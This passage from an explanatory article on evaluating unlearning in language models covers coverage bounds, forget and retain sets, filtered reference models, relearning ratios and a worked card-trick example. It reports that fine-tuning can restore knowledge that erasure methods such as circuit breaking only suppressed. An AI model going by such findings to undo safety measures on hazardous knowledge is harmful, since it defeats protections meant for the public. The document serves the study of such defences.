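p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is higher if one of the tested concepts turns out to be intact:

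| Concepts drawn | Upper limit if all are gone | Upper limit if one is intact |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The limit applies only to the list from which evaluators drew the sample. Suppose the experts overlooked a fifth of the real scope and the erasure left all of that fifth intact. Even if all sixty sampled concepts test as erased, about 24% of the real scope could still be intact. The limit also fails if evaluators pick concepts because they are famous or easy to write questions about. Sixty questions about ten concepts count as only ten draws.

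The calculation also assumes that the test detects every intact concept in the sample. If it detects each one only with probability s, the limit rises to about 3/(ns), so a test that misses 40% of intact concepts raises the limit for 60 draws from about 5% to 8.3%. The test can also make an erased concept look intact. A model that guesses on ten four-option questions gets six or more right about 2% of the time, so among 60 erased concepts, about one would look intact. Evaluators should use new questions to retest any concept that looks intact.

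A model can also answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without the knowledge they are meant to test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the evaluator never shows the model the options together, but compares the probability the model assigns to each.

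Finally, the limit gives every concept equal weight, but the surviving 5% could be the most dangerous. Experts should mark the concepts that would help an attacker most, and evaluators should test all of them.

### Separate scores for what should go and what should stay

A single average can hide damage close to the target, so Ataee and Triantafillou use three sets: the material to forget, adjacent material to keep, and general material to keep. They applied 12 unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how much of its original accuracy it lost on WMDP's questions (the forget set) and on three neighbouring MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security). With RMU, the model lost 48% of its accuracy on the forget set and 28% on the adjacent subjects. With Adaptive-RMU, a variant, it lost 54% and 49%, so the variant was much less selective.

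These percentages become misleading when a model is reduced to guessing. Two of the methods that wrecked the model removed 55% of its accuracy on the forget questions and 59% on the adjacent ones. The drop was probably larger on the adjacent questions because the original model scored higher on them, not because the methods did more harm there. Scores corrected for guessing would avoid this problem.

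Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning had changed the squared gradients of the loss on each set of texts. These gradients show how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method from which NPO developed, changed them by 7.6% on the forget texts and 17.8% on the adjacent ones, although accuracy on the adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%. Across all 12 methods, the selectivity of these internal changes was almost uncorrelated with the selectivity of the changes in accuracy (−0.13). This correlation means little, because seven of the methods had either done almost nothing or ruined the model. But for four of the other five, the two measures pointed in opposite directions.

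Ataee and Triantafillou recommend treating such a disagreement as a reason to test the model further. It doesn't show which measure is right, because sensitivity can change without any loss of knowledge, and a few hundred multiple-choice questions can miss damage.

The general set is also needed to interpret relearning. After a small amount of retraining, accuracy on the forget questions rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for Adaptive-RMU, but by no more than about one point for three of the destructive methods. The models produced by those three methods recovered little because they no longer worked, but someone who saw only the relearning figures would choose one of those methods.

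### A model that never learned the material

Evaluators also need a reference model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* explains that the right reference for a whole concept is a model trained without any example of it. Leaving out only the forget set is not enough, because the model could learn the same things from other texts. Some abilities have no such reference. For example, image models learn to detect edges from almost every picture, so there is no natural set of examples to leave out.

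Because retraining is so expensive, evaluations of large models rely on proxies, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes. But researchers have built reference models at smaller scales by filtering the unwanted material out of the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents, dropping any that contained at least two terms from a list taken from WMDP's biology texts. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

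The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on the hazardous material, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that pushes activations on the forget texts away from their original directions.

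O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and put the relevant abstract in front of each one. This largely removed the effect of filtering, because the filtered models could read the facts they had never learned. Models with circuit breaking did not make use of the abstracts, so that method had blocked the use of information about the subject even when it was in the prompt. Evaluators should therefore run the test both with and without documents if users will be able to supply them.

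Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To choose which tokens to remove, they used 600 medical SAE features to label example texts, without editing the features, and then trained a classifier that needs little compute on the labels. For the largest model, token filtering had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for filtering whole documents.

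A probe can recognise a subject that a model has barely learned. A linear probe could tell medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, even though the filtered models were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Evaluators who think no probe should be able to read the concept can keep linear guardedness as a test, but they should choose a probe that fails on the reference model.

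Filtered references are not perfectly clean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists filtering errors among the difficulties, along with cost and the need to judge harmfulness in context. Even small leaks can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from scraps quoted in English documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines the unwanted knowledge to designated weights during training. Unlabelled documents containing that knowledge then mostly update those weights as well.

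### Relearning speed against the reference

Relearning must also be measured against the reference, because a method that fails against a baseline of zero can pass against the reference. In one experiment in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, with ten classes of image, relearning raised average accuracy on the missing class to 33% in the reference, 32% after a simple unlearning method called Finetune, and 95% after another called DELETE. Finetune therefore failed only when measured against zero, while DELETE failed against both baselines.

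For language models, a convenient measure is the amount of fine-tuning the erased model needs to reach a fixed score, divided by the amount the reference model needs. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the erased model still had some of the knowledge. Both models must be fine-tuned on the same texts with the same training settings. The texts should also match the forget set in sentence form. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, this match made a difference both when unlearning had changed all the weights and when it had changed only a small added set.

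A ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the model knows even less than one that never learned the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and also interrupted training every 50 steps for a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They compared this with filtering alone, with token filtering, and with RMU applied after filtering. For models of about 1 billion parameters, the results relative to an unfiltered model were:

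| Method | Rise in loss, medical questions | Rise in loss, biology questions | Medical tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with gradient ascent (DETER) | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Reversing DETER's effect took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as reversing that of document filtering alone. DETER's models had seen more medical text than the filtered ones, so less exposure to medicine can't explain the extra resistance. The gradient ascent must have made medicine harder to learn. RMU damaged answers to medical questions the most, but fine-tuning reversed its effect on medical text almost as quickly as that of filtering alone.

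The amounts in the table are small. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is not enough to teach much medicine. The models had to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, and they may have done so partly by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, which may help explain why their filtered models took so much longer to relearn. Evaluators who care about facts should measure relearning by testing factual knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also prove, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

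Reference models can also show whether a measure of forgetting works. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 models on the facts about some of TOFU's invented authors and 30 on similar material without those facts, then checked how well 12 common measures distinguished the two groups. ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between an answer and the correct one, gave the higher score to the model that knew the facts in only 79% of comparisons. Many wrong answers share most of their words with the right one. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended the comparison to 20 measures and 150 unlearned models. The paper's own measure, which changes a model's activations and observes the effect, performed best. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) runs a similar check on 13 measures for models that handle both images and text.

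The two studies of language models used a 1-billion-parameter model and knowledge added by fine-tuning, which is easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. Doing well in this setting is a minimum requirement for a measure of completeness. Nobody yet knows whether a measure that meets it would detect hazardous biology knowledge hidden in a much larger model.

### Rebuilding a capability from harmless pieces

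A model could pass every test so far and still be able to do the harm. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. In their example, a model has unlearned a set of security exploits but works out new ones from basic programming concepts. Each of those concepts belongs on the list of things to keep. Testing the scope one concept at a time would show that every exploit was gone, and the coverage limit would be correct, but the model would still have the capability.

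A longer list of concepts would not help, because the model has to keep its ability to program. Evaluators also need to test the whole task, using a harmless substitute of similar difficulty, and compare the erased model with the original and the reference model. If the reference model can do the task, erasing the listed material will not prevent the erased model from doing it.

Defenders of erasure can argue that making a task harder is useful even if the model can still do it. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model correctly rebuilds the missing knowledge for each step half the time. If the user can check each step before moving on, the task takes 20 single-step attempts on average. If the user can check only the finished result, all ten steps must be right in the same attempt, which takes 1,024 attempts at the whole task on average. Erasure therefore offers much more protection when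 errors are hard to spot. This assumes the errors are independent and there is no easier route to the same result.

The filtering experiments support this reply for fine-tuning, since filtering greatly increased the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model can only repeat what it finds in a search, a person could have searched without it. But their models had only 6.9 billion parameters. A much more capable model could probably infer more from what it still knows, so how hard it is to rebuild a capability has to be measured in the model that people will use.

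### An example with card tricks

Suppose a society of magicians wants a chat model for its website that can talk about magic without revealing how card tricks work. Before testing the model, the magicians list 1,200 card-trick methods to erase. They also list knowledge the model should keep, including the rules of card games, probability and the lives of famous magicians. They can't agree about cheating at cards, so they put it on a separate list of disputed topics.

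The forget set covers 300 of the methods. Of the other 900, 700 are near it by at least one measure of distance and 200 are far from it by all of them. Most of the distant ones are tricks that work by arithmetic rather than sleight of hand, and texts about them read like number puzzles. The evaluators draw 60 methods at random from each group. They also have a reference model of the same size, trained without texts on card magic.

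| Test | View that it addresses | Original | Erased | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains methods in the forget set | Listed questions should fail | 88% | 2% | 3% |
| Explains unlisted methods, near group | Related concepts should go | 87% | 0% | 2% |
| Explains unlisted methods, far group | Related concepts should go | 83% | 25% | 5% |
| Knows the rules of card games | Other abilities should survive | 90% | 89% | 90% |
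| Knows the lives of magicians | Other abilities should survive | 81% | 60% | 79% |
| Probe recognises texts about card tricks | No probe should read the concept | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Explains held-out forget-set methods after retraining on the others | Further training should not restore it | n/a | 31% | 12% |
| Finds a way to do a newly invented trick | None of the five | 70% | 30% | 28% |

The model still explains 15 of the 60 methods sampled from the far group, which suggests that it can explain about 50 of the 200 (probably between 30 and 75). An evaluator who sampled only the near group would miss these and report that at most 5% of the unlisted methods were intact. The erasure also passes a test of whether a concept's features have been found and silenced, because the engineers switched off every SAE feature labelled as card magic. But they did not think to include the features for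 number puzzles, which the arithmetic tricks activate.

The probe's 97% is no evidence that the model retains any knowledge of methods, because the reference scores almost the same. Relearning does provide such evidence. The erased model reaches 31% and the reference 12%, so about 19 points of the recovery probably come from knowledge that the erasure had only suppressed. This would matter a great deal if the society planned to publish the weights, but it matters much less for a website, because visitors can't fine-tune the model.

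The last row shows the recombination problem. The erased model can work out 12 of 40 new tricks and the reference 11, presumably using knowledge of cards and of how people pay attention. Even a perfect erasure would leave this figure at about 28%, compared with 70% for the original model, so a visitor would get a working explanation less than half as often as before.

For the website, the erasure is incomplete because the model still explains about 50 arithmetic tricks. It is also too broad, because the model has lost much of its knowledge of magicians' lives. The society can't now decide that arithmetic tricks never mattered, since they were on its list before anyone saw the scores. The engineers should go back to the original model, add some of the arithmetic tricks to the forget set and the lives of magicians to the retain set, and repeat the erasure. The evaluators then have to draw a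 new sample of methods from outside the enlarged forget set, because the engineers have seen the results for the old one.
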